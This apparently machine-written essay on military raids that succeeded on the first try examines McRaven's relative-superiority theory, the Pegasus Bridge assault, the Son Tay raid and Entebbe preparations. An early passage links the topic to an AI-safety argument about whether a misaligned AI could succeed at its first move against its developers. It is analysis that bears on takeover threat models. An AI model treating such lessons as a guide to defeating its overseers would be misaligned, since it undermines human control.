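# Special operations that succeeded on the first attempt, and the role of rehearsal

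## Relative superiority: a theory of why small raids succeed

A special operation, in the narrow sense, is a raid by a small, specially prepared force on a single target, such as a fort, a ship, a prison camp or a house. In 1976 Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe in Uganda and freed the hostages from a hijacked airliner. In 2011 American commandos flew to a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and killed Osama bin Laden. The opponent reacts as soon as he understands what is happening. If the raid fails, he moves the prisoners or doubles the guard, and the attackers, having lost surprise, rarely get a second try. Some very difficult plans have nevertheless worked on the first attempt, meaning the one time they were carried out for real, with no earlier real try to learn from.

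Rehearsal is the usual explanation for why small raids succeed. Before a raid, the attackers practise on a physical copy of the target until they can do their parts in the dark. Other common explanations are simple plans and spare capacity, such as an extra helicopter or a second way in. Success on the first attempt also matters to an argument in AI safety, which holds that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend would visibly botch its first serious move against them because it could never have practised the real thing. Raids that worked the first time are some of the better evidence on whether that follows.

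Most later writers start from William H. McRaven's explanation in *Spec Ops* (1995), which he developed from his 1993 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. McRaven, then a US Navy SEAL officer, later commanded the bin Laden raid.

### Sixty-nine against 650

McRaven began from a puzzle in the work of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* still shapes military thinking. Clausewitz held that defence is the stronger form of fighting, so an attacker needs enough extra force to overcome it, and that superior numbers, if large enough, matter more than anything else in an engagement. By this reasoning a special operation should fail, because a small force is attacking a fortified position. McRaven uses that term broadly, to include a battleship behind anti-torpedo nets and a hijacked airliner as well as a fort.

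A force of 69 German glider troops attacked the Belgian fort of Eben Emael on 10 May 1940 and defeated its garrison of 650. The fort stood two hundred feet above the Meuse, according to a profile of McRaven in The Objective Standard, with its guns under steel domes and in concrete blockhouses designed to withstand shells and bombs. From there the Belgians could destroy the bridges that German tanks needed. The Germans landed their gliders beside the guns and blew the guns up with shaped charges, which concentrate the blast so that it bores through armour. The Belgians fought on for another day, but McRaven puts the turning point within the first five minutes.

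Half a century later McRaven went to Munich to interview Rudolf Witzig, who had led the assault force. Witzig had worked from aerial photographs and from blueprints supplied by a German subcontractor that had helped build the fort. On a practice airfield he set out markers at the exact distances between the guns and walked each man to his own target. The pilots practised until they could take off at night and land on grass within fifteen to thirty yards of the right spot, and the troops also trained on Czechoslovak forts that were harder than the real one. McRaven told the Academy of Achievement that he had been collecting a list of principles until Witzig remarked that he seemed to be developing a theory. He spent another six to eight months turning the list into a theory.

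The theory's central idea is relative superiority, McRaven's term for the condition in which a small force gains a "decisive advantage" over a larger or well-defended enemy. The advantage can be local and brief. The Germans on top of Eben Emael never outnumbered the garrison, but for some minutes they could destroy the guns and the garrison could do very little to stop them.

An attacking force gains relative superiority at a pivotal moment, which may come before the fighting starts. In 1942 the British packed an old destroyer, HMS *Campbeltown*, with four and a quarter tons of explosives and rammed her into the dry dock at the German-held French port of Saint-Nazaire. McRaven places the pivotal moment two miles short of the dock, when the ship reached the outer harbour, because from there the Germans could no longer stop her.

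The attackers then have to keep what they have gained. In 1943, Otto Skorzeny's German glider force seized Benito Mussolini four minutes after landing at the hotel on the Gran Sasso where Italian troops were holding him, but it still had to get him off the mountain and back to Rome. McRaven thinks this stage often depends on courage, intellect, boldness and perseverance, which Clausewitz called the moral factors. His example is Luigi Durand de la Penne, an Italian frogman who rode a manned torpedo into Alexandria harbour in 1941. The torpedo sank into the mud beneath the battleship HMS *Valiant*, his partner lost consciousness and floated to the surface, and Durand de la Penne spent forty minutes working the torpedo into position alone.

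A force that loses relative superiority seldom gets it back. *Assault Airlift* (Damron, 2017), a thesis that adapts the theory for aircrews, quotes McRaven's explanation that a small force has little firepower, so once it loses the initiative "the stronger form of warfare generally prevails." Damron's example is again Saint-Nazaire, where only part of the force had relative superiority. *Campbeltown* completed its mission, but other commandos who tried to land nearby at the Old Mole and the Old Entrance failed with heavy casualties.

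### The graph

McRaven also drew the idea as a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and the probability of completing the mission on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the point of vulnerability, where the attackers reach the enemy's first line of defences, and climbs as they get past each obstacle. It jumps when they gain relative superiority. The risk is often greatest just before this point, because defences tend to stiffen near the target. Schroden (2020), in *Why Special Operations?*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, interprets the jump as a true discontinuity. After the jump, the curve keeps rising until the mission is complete, provided the force holds its advantage.

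The space above the curve, called the area of vulnerability, is the remaining chance of failure added up over time. A force can shrink it by improving its odds or by taking less time. That risk comes from friction, Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors and delays that separate a plan from what happens, such as bad weather, a misunderstood order, a broken radio or a sentry who is awake. The longer the attackers take to gain relative superiority, the more friction they meet while they are still the weaker side.

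Michael Mooney of the US Naval War College, in the journal Inter Populum (2023), applied McRaven's graph to a raid that McRaven had not studied, Operation Deadstick. In the first minutes of D-Day, Major John Howard and a force of 181 men flew to Normandy in six gliders to seize two neighbouring bridges, over the Caen Canal and the River Orne, before the Germans could blow them up. Parachutists would have needed time to assemble, and in that time a defender could have destroyed the bridges by pressing a button. General Richard Gale, who commanded the airborne division, got the idea from studying Eben Emael. His plan relied on a German hesitating over the switch: "a moment or two was all that I knew we would get."

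Mooney sets the point of vulnerability at seven minutes past midnight, when the first gliders crossed the French coast and cast off from the bombers towing them. His curve dips almost at once, because one glider was heading for the wrong river. At 00:16 the leading glider stopped less than fifty yards from the canal bridge. By 00:21 five gliders were down and the British held the canal bridge. Mooney marks relative superiority at this point, fourteen minutes after the start. News of the second bridge's capture came at 00:26. Howard had orders to hold both bridges until relieved, but the first paratroopers did not reach him until 02:00. Mooney's area of vulnerability widens again over the 94 minutes between that news and their arrival, which he considers the most precarious part of the night. When German tanks came at 01:30, a sergeant stopped the first at thirty yards with the only anti-tank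 weapon that still worked.

McRaven warned that "holding actions are not conducive to special operations," a line that Ciprian Clipa, a Romanian special forces officer, quotes in a Small Wars Journal review (2025) of the book. According to the figures Clipa gives for McRaven's graph of the Gran Sasso rescue, nine men from Skorzeny's glider faced 250 Italian guards and gained relative superiority after four minutes, with a period of vulnerability that took up 12 per cent of the mission. On Mooney's times, Howard's force needed almost the same share, fourteen of the 113 minutes between casting off and relief, but it came closest to losing the bridge afterwards. A force that gains relative superiority quickly can therefore still face most of its danger while it waits for relief.

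The vertical axis needs some caution because a raid happens only once, and a probability can't be calculated from one result. Whoever draws the curve relies on judgement, usually knowing how the raid ended. McRaven did not claim otherwise. He told the Academy of Achievement that he wanted officers to be able to look at an operation in advance, "not analytically, but kind of intellectually," and ask whether they would reach relative superiority soon enough and keep it long enough. The curve's starting point is also a choice. Damron notes that McRaven conceded this, and moves the starting point back to when the force sets out.

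### Six principles, two of them in tension

The graph shows what a successful raid looks like. McRaven argues that six principles make such a raid possible by keeping friction low enough for a small force to survive. He assigns them to three phases.

Planning has one principle, simplicity, which McRaven breaks into three elements. Planners limit the objectives to the vital ones, gather intelligence good enough to reduce the unknowns, and innovate by finding new equipment or an unexpected tactic that removes an obstacle, as the gliders and shaped charges did at Eben Emael. He gives Saint-Nazaire as an example of a plan that was too complex. It assigned eleven major targets to 257 commandos from eight units, and he estimated that at any one point about fifty groups might have to act on their own and then reassemble to leave.

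McRaven identifies two principles of preparation, security and repetition. Security means concealing when the raid will come and, to a lesser degree, how; the defenders of a valuable target already assume that someone may attack it. Repetition means practice. Routine drill sharpens the skills of individuals and units, and full-dress rehearsals "unmask weaknesses in the plan."

Surprise, speed and purpose apply to a raid's execution. Since the enemy is on guard, surprise means catching him where or when he is least ready, through deception, timing or a weak spot in his defences. Speed means reaching the objective as fast as possible. Purpose means that every man understands the main aim and pursues it whatever else happens. McRaven disagreed with tacticians who think surprise alone decides these raids. He argued that an attacker gains nothing by surprising an enemy he is not equipped to fight.

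The principles depend on one another. McRaven drew them as an inverted pyramid with planning at the narrow base because a complicated plan is harder to hide and to rehearse. A force that has neither hidden nor rehearsed its plan will struggle to achieve surprise or speed.

Security and repetition also conflict. The rehearsals that teach most involve the whole force, the real equipment and something that looks like the target, and these are the ones an enemy is most likely to notice. An article on rehearsal technique in Armchair General, a military history magazine, warns that where surprise matters, some types of rehearsal are more likely to give the plan away. In Normandy, the Germans were already preparing to plant poles in the fields beside the bridges to wreck gliders. On the morning of 6 June, Howard's men captured two Italian labourers who were putting the poles in and had orders to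 finish by that evening. If the Germans had heard that a British company was practising on a pair of adjacent bridges, they might have done the work a day or two earlier, which would have been enough to keep the gliders away from the bridges.

Howard got round the difficulty by teaching his men the layout of the target without telling them its location. They practised the assault for weeks before he told them, on 1 June, where the bridges were. By then the army had isolated them on their airfield. Too much secrecy can also harm a mission. McRaven found an example in the Saint-Nazaire raid, which planners kept secret from the pilots who were meant to support it. In his view, the pilots "never developed a sense of purpose for the mission," and that part of the plan failed. He concluded that security should never be so tight that it hampers preparation. The theory does not define how tight that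 is, so planners have to guess.

### What counts as rehearsal

Saying that a unit rehearsed a raid can refer to its general training or to practice for that specific mission. General training builds skills that a unit brings to any task. Howard took over his company in early 1942 and drilled it in night fighting, demolitions and street combat for two years before it received a target. Mission-specific rehearsal is practice of one plan against one target, and Howard's company did this only in the last weeks before D-Day. The two are easy to confuse when a raid succeeds, but a force with a great deal of general skill may need little practice of the particular plan.

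U.S. Army doctrine lists six techniques for rehearsing a specific mission: network (over the radio or a computer link), map, sketch map, terrain model, reduced force and full dress. In a full-dress rehearsal, as the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* describes it, every member of the unit performs his tasks on the expected timeline, at a site with a similar layout. In a reduced-force rehearsal, only the key leaders take part. A terrain-model rehearsal uses a miniature of the area. People learn where things are and in what order events should happen, but they cannot discover that a door is too narrow or that a task takes twice as long as planned. The instructor may add complications to any of these rehearsals to see how people react and to practise the alternatives.

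Howard's force used most of this range. He marked out the river, the canal and the two bridges in tape at their true distances, and men playing the defenders wore German uniforms, carried captured German weapons and tried to shout their orders in German. At his request, the army's map specialists then found a place outside Exeter where a river and a canal ran side by side under one road, and the company attacked the bridges there for six days and nights. The glider pilots made 43 training flights. They also studied a relief model of the coast that showed individual houses and bushes, and watched a colour film simulating their approach, shot by sliding a camera down a slanting wire above the model.

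Mooney records that the rehearsals showed Howard he could not command at both bridges in the dark, so he gave the river bridge to his deputy, Captain Brian Priday. They also showed him that the gliders might land in any order or not at all, so he had every platoon learn every other platoon's task and had the infantry learn the basics of the engineers' work. On the night, Priday's glider landed beside a bridge over the River Dives, some six miles away, which took a sixth of the force out of the action. All three platoon commanders at the canal bridge were killed or wounded. The rehearsed sequence broke down within minutes, but the company still took both bridges because rehearsal had shown Howard that the sequence was the part of the plan most likely to fail.

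When the engineers climbed under the canal bridge to cut the wires, they found that the Germans had prepared it for demolition but had not fitted the explosives. The design of the raid, with its gliders and its fourteen minutes, rested on the belief that a man at a switch could destroy the bridge in an instant. Rehearsal could not test that belief, which turned out to be wrong in Howard's favour. He might have succeeded even if the explosives had been in place, but because they were not, the raid is weaker evidence for the value of speed than it first appears.

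### How far the theory reaches

McRaven built the theory from eight raids, six of them from the Second World War.

| Raid | Year | Attackers | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eben Emael, Belgium | 1940 | German glider troops | Knock out a fort's guns |
| Alexandria, Egypt | 1941 | Italian frogmen on manned torpedoes | Sink British battleships in harbour |
| Saint-Nazaire, France | 1942 | British commandos and sailors | Wreck a dry dock |
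| Gran Sasso, Italy | 1943 | German glider force | Free Benito Mussolini |
| *Tirpitz*, Norway | 1943 | British midget submarines | Disable a German battleship |
| Cabanatuan, Philippines | 1945 | US Army Rangers | Free prisoners of war |
| Son Tay, North Vietnam | 1970 | US Army Special Forces | Free American prisoners of war |
| Entebbe, Uganda | 1976 | Israeli commandos | Free hostages |

Nearly all of these raids are famous because they succeeded, so the list cannot show how often forces that followed the same principles failed. Schroden reports that most later authors make two other criticisms. McRaven's theory is "a" theory of special operations, not "the" theory, and it covers only direct action, which means short raids to seize, destroy, capture or recover something. Official American doctrine also counts psychological operations, civil affairs and reconnaissance as special operations.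 McRaven had said much of this himself. He believed the theory applied more widely, but stated that he had derived it from the eight cases alone, and that all eight had "virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence."

The restriction to raids matters little for a study of first attempts, since the need to succeed the first time is most acute in raids. The remark about resources matters more, because a theory drawn from forces that could ask for almost any photograph, aircraft or training ground may be of little use in judging what a force can do without them.

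Damron argues that McRaven's theory concentrates on reaching the objective and neglects getting out again. Several of the wartime raids were close to one-way missions, which a country fighting for its survival may accept but a modern democracy will not. Elected officials called a 2017 American raid in Yemen a failure, although the force collected the intelligence it was sent for and lost one man. James Kiras, in *Special Operations and Strategy*, doubts that studies of single "great raids" explain much about lasting strategic effect. But Douglas Johnson of the US Army War College, who admired the book's "humility and tentativeness," quotes McRaven as having developed the theory "primarily to explain the tactical success" of such missions. Clipa objects that the principles can sound too deterministic, leaving out luck, better technology and the enemy's mistakes. At least two of these factors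 were present in Deadstick, where the explosives were missing and a German tank commander fled and reported that the British had heavy anti-tank guns.

McRaven claims that relative superiority is necessary for success but does not guarantee it. He is plainly right that it does not guarantee success, but the claim that it is necessary is hard to test, because an analyst finds the moment of decisive advantage by looking back over a raid that worked, and such a raid will always seem to contain one. The six principles are easier to test, since an observer can check before the force leaves whether the plan is simple, whether the secret has held and how often the men have practised. McRaven thought the American raid on Son Tay in 1970 followed the principles so well that he called it the best modern example of a successful special operation, even though the raiders found no prisoners there.

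## Son Tay, 1970: a heavily rehearsed raid on an empty prison

In May 1970, American photo analysts noticed that prisoners in a walled compound at Son Tay, 23 miles west of Hanoi, had laid out their clothes to spell SAR, for "search and rescue". Amidon (2005), in *Groupthink, Politics, and the Decision to Attempt the Son Tay Rescue*, adds that rocks in the yard spelled out in Morse code that at least six men would die without help. The analysts came to believe that North Vietnam was holding about 70 Americans there, with some 45 guards.

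The camp stood alone among rice fields, so a rescue seemed possible, but enemy reinforcements were close. Segelhorst (2022), in *The Son Tay Raid*, cites an American intelligence estimate of nearly 12,000 soldiers within a twenty-minute drive. Seals (2020), in *Operation IVORY COAST, a "Mission of Mercy"*, an official Army history, puts the number at 3,400 within 25 miles. Either way, the rescuers would have to leave before those troops could arrive.

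Brigadier General Donald Blackburn, who handled special activities for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set up a planning group. The group considered placing troops in Laos beforehand but dropped the idea for fear of alerting the North Vietnamese, according to McRaven's chapter on the raid, reproduced on the website Weapons and Warfare. The planners chose instead to fly 56 Special Forces soldiers from Thailand at night in low-flying helicopters. On 8 August the Joint Chiefs formed a task group for the raid under Brigadier General LeRoy Manor of the Air Force, with Colonel Arthur "Bull" Simons of the Army as his deputy.

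The soldiers would fly in three groups, each in its own helicopter. An assault group of 14 would land inside the walls and free the prisoners. A command group of 20 and a support group of 22 would land outside the south wall, clear the nearby buildings and block the roads. According to Segelhorst, the planners allowed 26 minutes on the ground because they expected serious reinforcements after 30.

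The air plan was much larger. Two C-130 transports with special navigation equipment would lead the helicopters and a flight of A-1 attack planes through gaps in the radar cover, while fighters circled above and Navy aircraft staged a false raid on the port of Haiphong. McRaven counts 116 aircraft from seven airfields and three carriers. Simplicity is the first of his six principles, and the ground plan, which gave each man a short list of tasks, met it far better than the air plan did.

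### A helicopter to throw away

The courtyard was slightly larger than a volleyball court and surrounded by forty-foot trees. The planners still wanted the assault group to land there, because landing inside the walls would gain a few seconds of surprise. They assigned the landing to an HH-3, which was smaller than the HH-53s carrying the other two groups.

In August the task group was still working out how much fuel the HH-3 would need to fly home, but by November it had decided to abandon the helicopter. A short paper filed with the Joint Contingency Task Force's *Training Plan* gives the reasons. The crew could probably have taken off again, but planning for that would have complicated the training and added a few seconds of hovering at the most dangerous moment. The rotor blades might also have thrown debris at the soldiers and prisoners. If the crew was leaving the helicopter behind,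 it only had to land fast. Having aircraft to spare let the planners remove a difficult step from the plan. They put a timed explosive charge aboard the HH-3 and arranged for the assault group to leave in the larger helicopters.

McRaven, quoted in The Objective Standard, writes that the landing at first seemed too difficult but became easier after "hundreds of flying hours and a dozen rehearsals". The task group also trained crews on the UH-1, an even smaller helicopter, in case the HH-3 could not fit.

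### From daylight drills to live fire

The task group trained at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Its August 1970 plan listed 24 air missions, starting with daytime formation flights by the helicopters. One early night flight was to begin an hour before dark so that the A-1 pilots could get into formation while they could still see. The first practice assaults would be in daylight, with small parachutes dropped in place of flares while observers on the ground judged the timing. Later, crews would practise taking off at night with fifty people aboard each helicopter, or the same weight in ballast, and then rehearse rescuing airmen who had come down on the way. Two shortened versions of the whole raid came near the end of the list, and one complete run came last.

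The ground troops' programme allotted sixty hours to shooting at night, twelve to shooting from helicopters, and fifty to building practice targets and a mock-up of the camp, since the men would learn the camp's layout by building it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied a tabletop model, code-named Barbara, with a viewing device that showed the camp from any angle and under different phases of the moon.

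Training ran later than planned. Seals dates its start to 9 September. The men began with a refresher in basic skills, then moved on to the mock-up, first by day and then at night. Air and ground forces began training together on 28 September and flew full missions from October. Segelhorst writes that the raiders reviewed each rehearsal and then adjusted the plan. Crews often flew a mission in the afternoon, discussed its problems and flew it again after dark.

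Rehearsal flights exposed problems that nobody could have solved on paper. A C-130 normally cruised at about 250 knots at low level, but the helicopters could manage only about 105, ten knots above the C-130's stall speed. The helicopter pilots learned to fly close behind its wings, where the airflow helped pull them along. The A-1s could not fly slowly enough to stay with the helicopters. Their pilots tried circling and weaving, and the task group then gave them a separate formation behind the second C-130.

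### What "170 rehearsals" means

Most accounts report that the raiders rehearsed about 170 times. Segelhorst reports more than 170 rehearsals, as many as six in 24 hours, all with live ammunition. Seals and Amidon give the same total. A reader could easily take this to mean 170 run-throughs of the raid from take-off to return.

The task group described its rehearsals more modestly. McRaven's chapter, in the text on Weapons and Warfare, quotes it as recording that the force had exercised "every facet of the operation", more than 170 times in total. That appears to be a count of exercises, most of them covering only part of the raid.

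The flying hours confirm that the 170 must have been mostly attacks on the mock-up and drills of single phases, with far fewer full-dress rehearsals. For one complete mission, the training plan allowed six hours each for three HH-53s and two A-1s, or thirty flying hours before counting any other aircraft. Amidon reports that the crews logged 1,017 hours in all their preparation. That was enough for about 34 complete missions if they flew nothing else, and they spent much of their time on smaller pieces. Six complete missions in a day were also impossible, since the round trip to Son Tay took about five hours.

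The full runs tested things that the drills could not. When Blackburn watched one on 20 October, a navigation error in flight made the ground force between three and seven minutes late. A staff journal that Seals quotes describes him as "very displeased". Amidon dates the force's readiness to 7 October, almost two weeks before this error.

Manor had identified two periods with suitable moonlight, 21 to 25 October and 21 to 25 November. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, ruled out October because the White House was making its first approaches to China. The raiders used the extra month to further rehearse the main plan and its alternatives.

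### What secrecy cost

The mock-up was made of timber posts with cloth stretched between them to mark the walls. Seals writes that the task group took it down after each day's training for security, and Amidon writes that they did so before Soviet satellites passed overhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018) calls this story "an abiding myth". It cites John Gargus, the lead navigator, who said that the Air Force had photographed the site from above and found that it looked like "a stockyard in repair".

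Gargus makes a good case that nobody needed to dismantle the mock-up, but that does not quite prove that nobody did, and the official Army history repeated the story two years after the article appeared. If the troops did take it down every day, they lost time to the work and could use the site only at certain hours. Either way, the troops could learn distances, positions and the order of events from a cloth outline, but it could not show pilots what real trees would do to their rotor blades.

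Secrecy caused clearer problems outside Florida. In the Department of Defense's *Transcript of Notes Taken at Debriefing at SOF Headquarters, Eglin AFB, Florida* (1970), the airmen describe how a handful of officers arranged support across South-East Asia in person because they could not use messages or telephones. They spent more time waiting in passenger terminals than coordinating the mission. Intelligence officers reached Thailand late, partly because helicopter pilots had taken seats meant for them. Ground crews loaded some A-1s with tracer ammunition against the pilots' request, and one pilot found out when he fired it. A Navy captain attributed much of what went right to "sheer luck".

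None of this did serious harm. But the raiders had left their training helicopters and A-1s in the United States and were flying aircraft that other units had prepared. Those units had not joined the rehearsals and could not know what they were preparing for. Most of the soldiers learned the target's name only a few hours before take-off.

### Blue, Red and Green

Because each group had its own helicopter, one crash or breakdown could remove a whole group. A declassified Department of Defense briefing lists an alternate plan for the loss of each group.

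| Plan | Missing group | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Assault | The command group breaches the wall and frees the prisoners; the support group takes over everything outside |
| Red | Command | The assault group works inside as planned; the support group secures the surroundings and runs the evacuation |
| Green | Support | The assault group works inside as planned; the command group secures the surroundings and runs the evacuation |

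There was no plan for losing two groups at once. The air force dealt with the same danger mainly by taking spare aircraft. Manor explained that the second C-130 was mainly there in case the first broke down, and two empty HH-53s flew as reserves.

Manor brought the raid forward by a day, to the night of 20 November, because a typhoon was approaching. Soon after the helicopters left Thailand, an unidentified aircraft flew through their formation and scattered them, but they regrouped. They arrived over Son Tay within thirty seconds of the planned time.

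The serious mistake came in the last mile or so. A few hundred metres south of the camp stood another compound, which American maps labelled a secondary school. The pilot of the leading gunship began to attack it, recognised his error and turned towards the prison, and the HH-3 turned with him. But the helicopter behind them, carrying Simons and the support group, landed beside the school, unloaded and flew off. The pilot of the next helicopter, carrying the command group, saw what had happened and put Plan Green into effect.

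McRaven's chapter, also on Weapons and Warfare, describes how word of the change spread. Lieutenant Colonel Elliott Sydnor, who commanded the ground force, was sitting beside Captain Daniel Turner, the leader of the command group. He grabbed Turner's equipment harness, told him that Plan Green was on, and had his radio operator tell the rest. The men had practised the plan so often that they needed no further instructions. One team was out of radio contact and too far away to see a signal, so it carried out its original task and destroyed the camp's power station. Another received the order, but enemy fire, thick vegetation and a drainage ditch slowed it down.

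Meanwhile, Simons's group was fighting at the school. Its pilot realised his mistake and came back, and the group reached the prison nine minutes after landing in the wrong place. Sydnor's force then returned to the original plan, having changed plans twice in about ten minutes, under fire and in the dark.

Segelhorst describes the wrong landing as one of the contingencies the raiders had planned for, but according to the briefing, the planners wrote Plan Green only for a helicopter that crashed or turned back before reaching the target. The plan also worked for a helicopter that landed in the wrong field, because in each case the men at the prison had to do the missing support group's work. By preparing for the loss of a group, the planners had covered accidents they had not specifically foreseen.

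Some writers think the mistake saved lives. Amidon and Air & Space Forces Magazine both report that the raiders killed or engaged more than 100 soldiers at the school, possibly Chinese or Soviet advisers, who might otherwise have attacked the force at the prison. The evidence for this is poor. McRaven's detailed account mentions ten dead in one building at the school and four near another. Akarinohon's *Operation Ivory Coast*, an encyclopaedia entry, gives an American count of 42 guards killed in the raid and a Vietnamese count of six guards and seven civilians.

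The HH-3 landed inside the prison harder than expected. The trees had grown since the June photographs, and the rotor blades cut through several trunks. The impact threw a door gunner out of the aircraft, though he was unhurt, and a loose fire extinguisher broke another man's ankle. Captain Richard Meadows, who led the assault group, announced the rescue through a megaphone. Five minutes after landing, his men reached the cells and found them empty. They searched the camp again for another four minutes before he reported that there were no prisoners.

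The assault group then set off the charge in the HH-3 and withdrew to the pick-up point. The last helicopter took off 27 minutes after the raid began. No American died. A missile damaged one of the escorting fighters. Its crew ejected over Laos, and the two reserve helicopters picked them up.

### The prisoners had left in July

The Joint Chiefs approved the idea of a raid in mid-July. According to *The Son Tay Raid* (Barnett, 2015), the North Vietnamese moved the prisoners at just that time, so every rehearsal took place after the men had gone. Some writers have blamed flooding for the move, but Richard Dutton, an Air Force officer imprisoned at Son Tay, described it as a routine transfer to new quarters that the North Vietnamese had been building for some time.

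The August training plan begins from the statement that intelligence sources "have confirmed the presence of US personnel at Son Tay". The plan depended on this premise, but however often the raiders practised opening cells, they could not learn whether anyone was in the real ones. Howard's belief about the explosives at the canal bridge was also a premise that rehearsal could not check, but his error did his men no harm. At Son Tay the error removed the whole purpose of the raid. An unexpected boat would do the same to an American mission in North Korea in 2019.

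Signs that the camp was empty built up for months. Photographs from early summer showed prisoners in the yard, but by August the analysts saw less activity, and pictures available at a briefing on 8 October showed no sign of prisoners. Low-flying drones might have settled the matter, but of the eight the Americans sent, six broke down or were shot down by anti-aircraft fire. The last one banked directly over the camp and photographed the sky instead. High-altitude photographs in early November again suggested some activity.

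The best evidence came on 19 November, the day after President Nixon approved the raid. A North Vietnamese official in the ministry responsible for prisoners told the Americans that there were none at Son Tay and named another camp, Dong Hoi. The CIA had worked with him for more than a year without telling the planners about him, and had questioned him only when it could get no more drone photographs. Secrecy did more damage here than in Florida, because it kept the planners from a source who could have told them months earlier whether Son Tay held prisoners.

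Over the next twelve hours, Blackburn and his superiors tried to decide whether the prisoners were still at Son Tay. Lieutenant General Donald Bennett, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, brought Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, two about equal stacks of evidence. One indicated that the prisoners had moved, the other that they were still there. Bennett recommended going ahead. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, agreed, and later said he had not found the official's report believable.

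They had reasons for accepting some risk. Peace activists had just relayed word that six prisoners had died in captivity, the weather was worsening, and the administration hoped a raid would pressure North Vietnam in the peace talks. Bennett also relied on a "95 percent assurance" of success. But that figure, which Amidon calls contrived, was the chance that the raiders could carry out their mission safely. If Bennett's two stacks meant even odds that the camp was occupied, the chance of bringing anyone home was 0.95 times 0.5, or a little under half.

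A president might reasonably have accepted those odds, but nobody presented them to Nixon. At the final approval meeting, his advisers did not mention the lack of activity at the camp, and Laird did not tell him about the official's report. Kissinger later wrote that no briefing before the decision had raised the possibility of an empty camp. Amidon blames groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. He cites Admiral Harry Train, Moorer's assistant, who recalled having "fairly high confidence" twelve hours beforehand that the camp was empty, because nobody had walked on the grass for ten days.

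The launch procedures made this easier. The Department of Defense briefing set times for deciding whether the weather was good enough and instructed commanders to cancel if the enemy seemed to have learned what the target was, but it set no deadline for confirming that the prisoners were still there.

### A model operation that rescued nobody

The press treated the raid as a failure from the start. *The Washington Post* reported that it had failed, and twelve minutes into Laird's press conference a reporter asked him whom he blamed for the intelligence. Senator William Fulbright called the raid a major escalation of the war, and Senator Birch Bayh feared that the North Vietnamese might execute prisoners in response.

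McRaven reached the opposite verdict and called the raid "textbook material for future missions". He argued that the force had planned, rehearsed and carried out the mission exactly as it would have if prisoners had been in the camp. In his view, the planners and operators could not control whether the cells were empty. But he acknowledged that the planners could have placed an agent near the camp to check and had judged the risk too high. The uncertainty about the prisoners therefore resulted partly from the planners' own decision. Amidon ranked the planning and training as perhaps the best of any American special operation but condemned the decision to launch.

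Segelhorst goes further than McRaven and also calls the raid a strategic success. The North Vietnamese, fearing another attempt, closed their outlying camps and brought the prisoners together in Hanoi. Men who had spent years in solitary confinement now lived in groups, and Manor reported that their morale and health improved. But the raiders had set out to bring the prisoners home, and the last of them remained in captivity until 1973.

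Even the tactical success is less complete than McRaven suggests. The planners had allowed 26 minutes to free about 70 men, many of them probably weak or ill, count them and load them into helicopters one group at a time. The raiders took 27 minutes with no prisoners to evacuate. They spent some of that time on a second search and waiting for aircraft, so they might have kept to the timetable with prisoners as well. But they had carried out the evacuation, the part of the plan that mattered most to the prisoners, only in rehearsal.

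## Entebbe, 1976: a rescue prepared within a week

The Israeli commandos who landed at Entebbe on the night of 3 July 1976 had practised their mission for about a day, whereas the Son Tay raiders had trained for ten weeks.

Two Palestinians and two West Germans hijacked an Air France airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Paris with about 250 people aboard. They forced the pilot to fly to Entebbe in Uganda, whose dictator, Idi Amin, took their side. Most of the events below are from *Entebbe*, Correll's (2010) history for Air Force Magazine. The account of the Israeli preparations is largely from *Operation Entebbe as told by the commandos*, testimonies published by the Israeli news site Ynet in 2016. Times are Israeli, an hour behind Uganda's.

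| Day | The hijackers and hostages | The Israelis |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 27 June | Hijackers seize the plane seven minutes after it leaves Athens, then refuel in Libya | Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin tells his cabinet |
| Monday 28 June | The plane lands at Entebbe at 3:15 am; more hijackers join; the hostages move to a disused terminal | Commandos on alert stand down because Uganda is so far away |
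| Tuesday 29 June | Hijackers demand the release of 53 prisoners by 2 pm on Thursday | Officers discuss ways to attempt a rescue |
| Wednesday 30 June | Hijackers free 47 hostages | The commandos' commander is still in Sinai, preparing another operation |
| Thursday 1 July | Hijackers free 101 more and extend the deadline to 2 pm on Sunday | The government offers to negotiate; the commandos' commander gets his orders at 8 pm |
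| Friday 2 July | One hostage goes to hospital in Kampala | Drills by day, a full exercise at 7 pm, a test landing at night |
| Saturday 3 July | The first Israeli plane lands at 11:01 pm | Four planes leave Sinai for Uganda from 3:30 pm |

For most of the week, few soldiers took a rescue seriously. The job would fall to Sayeret Matkal, the army's elite commando unit, under Lieutenant Colonel Yonatan Netanyahu. Planners considered dropping naval commandos into Lake Victoria with rubber boats, until scouts found the shore lined with crocodiles. They also considered landing eight transport planes. Avi Weiss, the unit's intelligence officer, thought both ideas "borderline delusional". Newman reports in *IDF chief initially opposed 1976 Entebbe rescue* that the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Motta Gur, wanted to leave "fantasies" to fiction because the army knew too little about the target.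 Rabin told a parliamentary committee that Israel could get a force to Uganda, but added, "To return? I don't know," according to minutes that Ynet quoted in 2026.

On Thursday the released passengers could describe the terminal, and the new deadline gave the army three more days. SOFREP's *The True Story of the Hostage Rescue at Entebbe*, which relies heavily on Netanyahu's brother Iddo, puts the order to Netanyahu at 8 pm that day, 51 hours before the first plane landed. But the commandos had to leave their base late on Saturday morning, which left less than forty hours to plan, pack and practice. Many of the soldiers did not report for duty until eight on Friday morning.

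Major Muki Betser, another senior officer of the unit, says he was already working on a plan to storm the terminal while Netanyahu was in Sinai. The Netanyahu family and most of the soldiers who have testified credit Netanyahu with the final plan. The two claims are compatible, and together they suggest that planning began perhaps a day or two earlier, though practice did not.

### Friday's drills

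Shlomi Reisman, a sergeant, recalled that the commandos already knew how to storm a building and spent their time rehearsing what they had never done, such as tying a Mercedes and two Land Rovers inside a Hercules transport plane. Captain Giora Zussman timed them repeatedly as they drove the vehicles out. A faster exit would get them to the terminal sooner after the ramp opened.

The cars were part of a disguise. Amin had visited the hostages several times, and he usually travelled in a black Mercedes with an escort. The commandos therefore planned to drive up in Ugandan uniforms, as if he were visiting again. They found a white Mercedes and painted it black, although Correll writes that Amin had by then switched to a white one.

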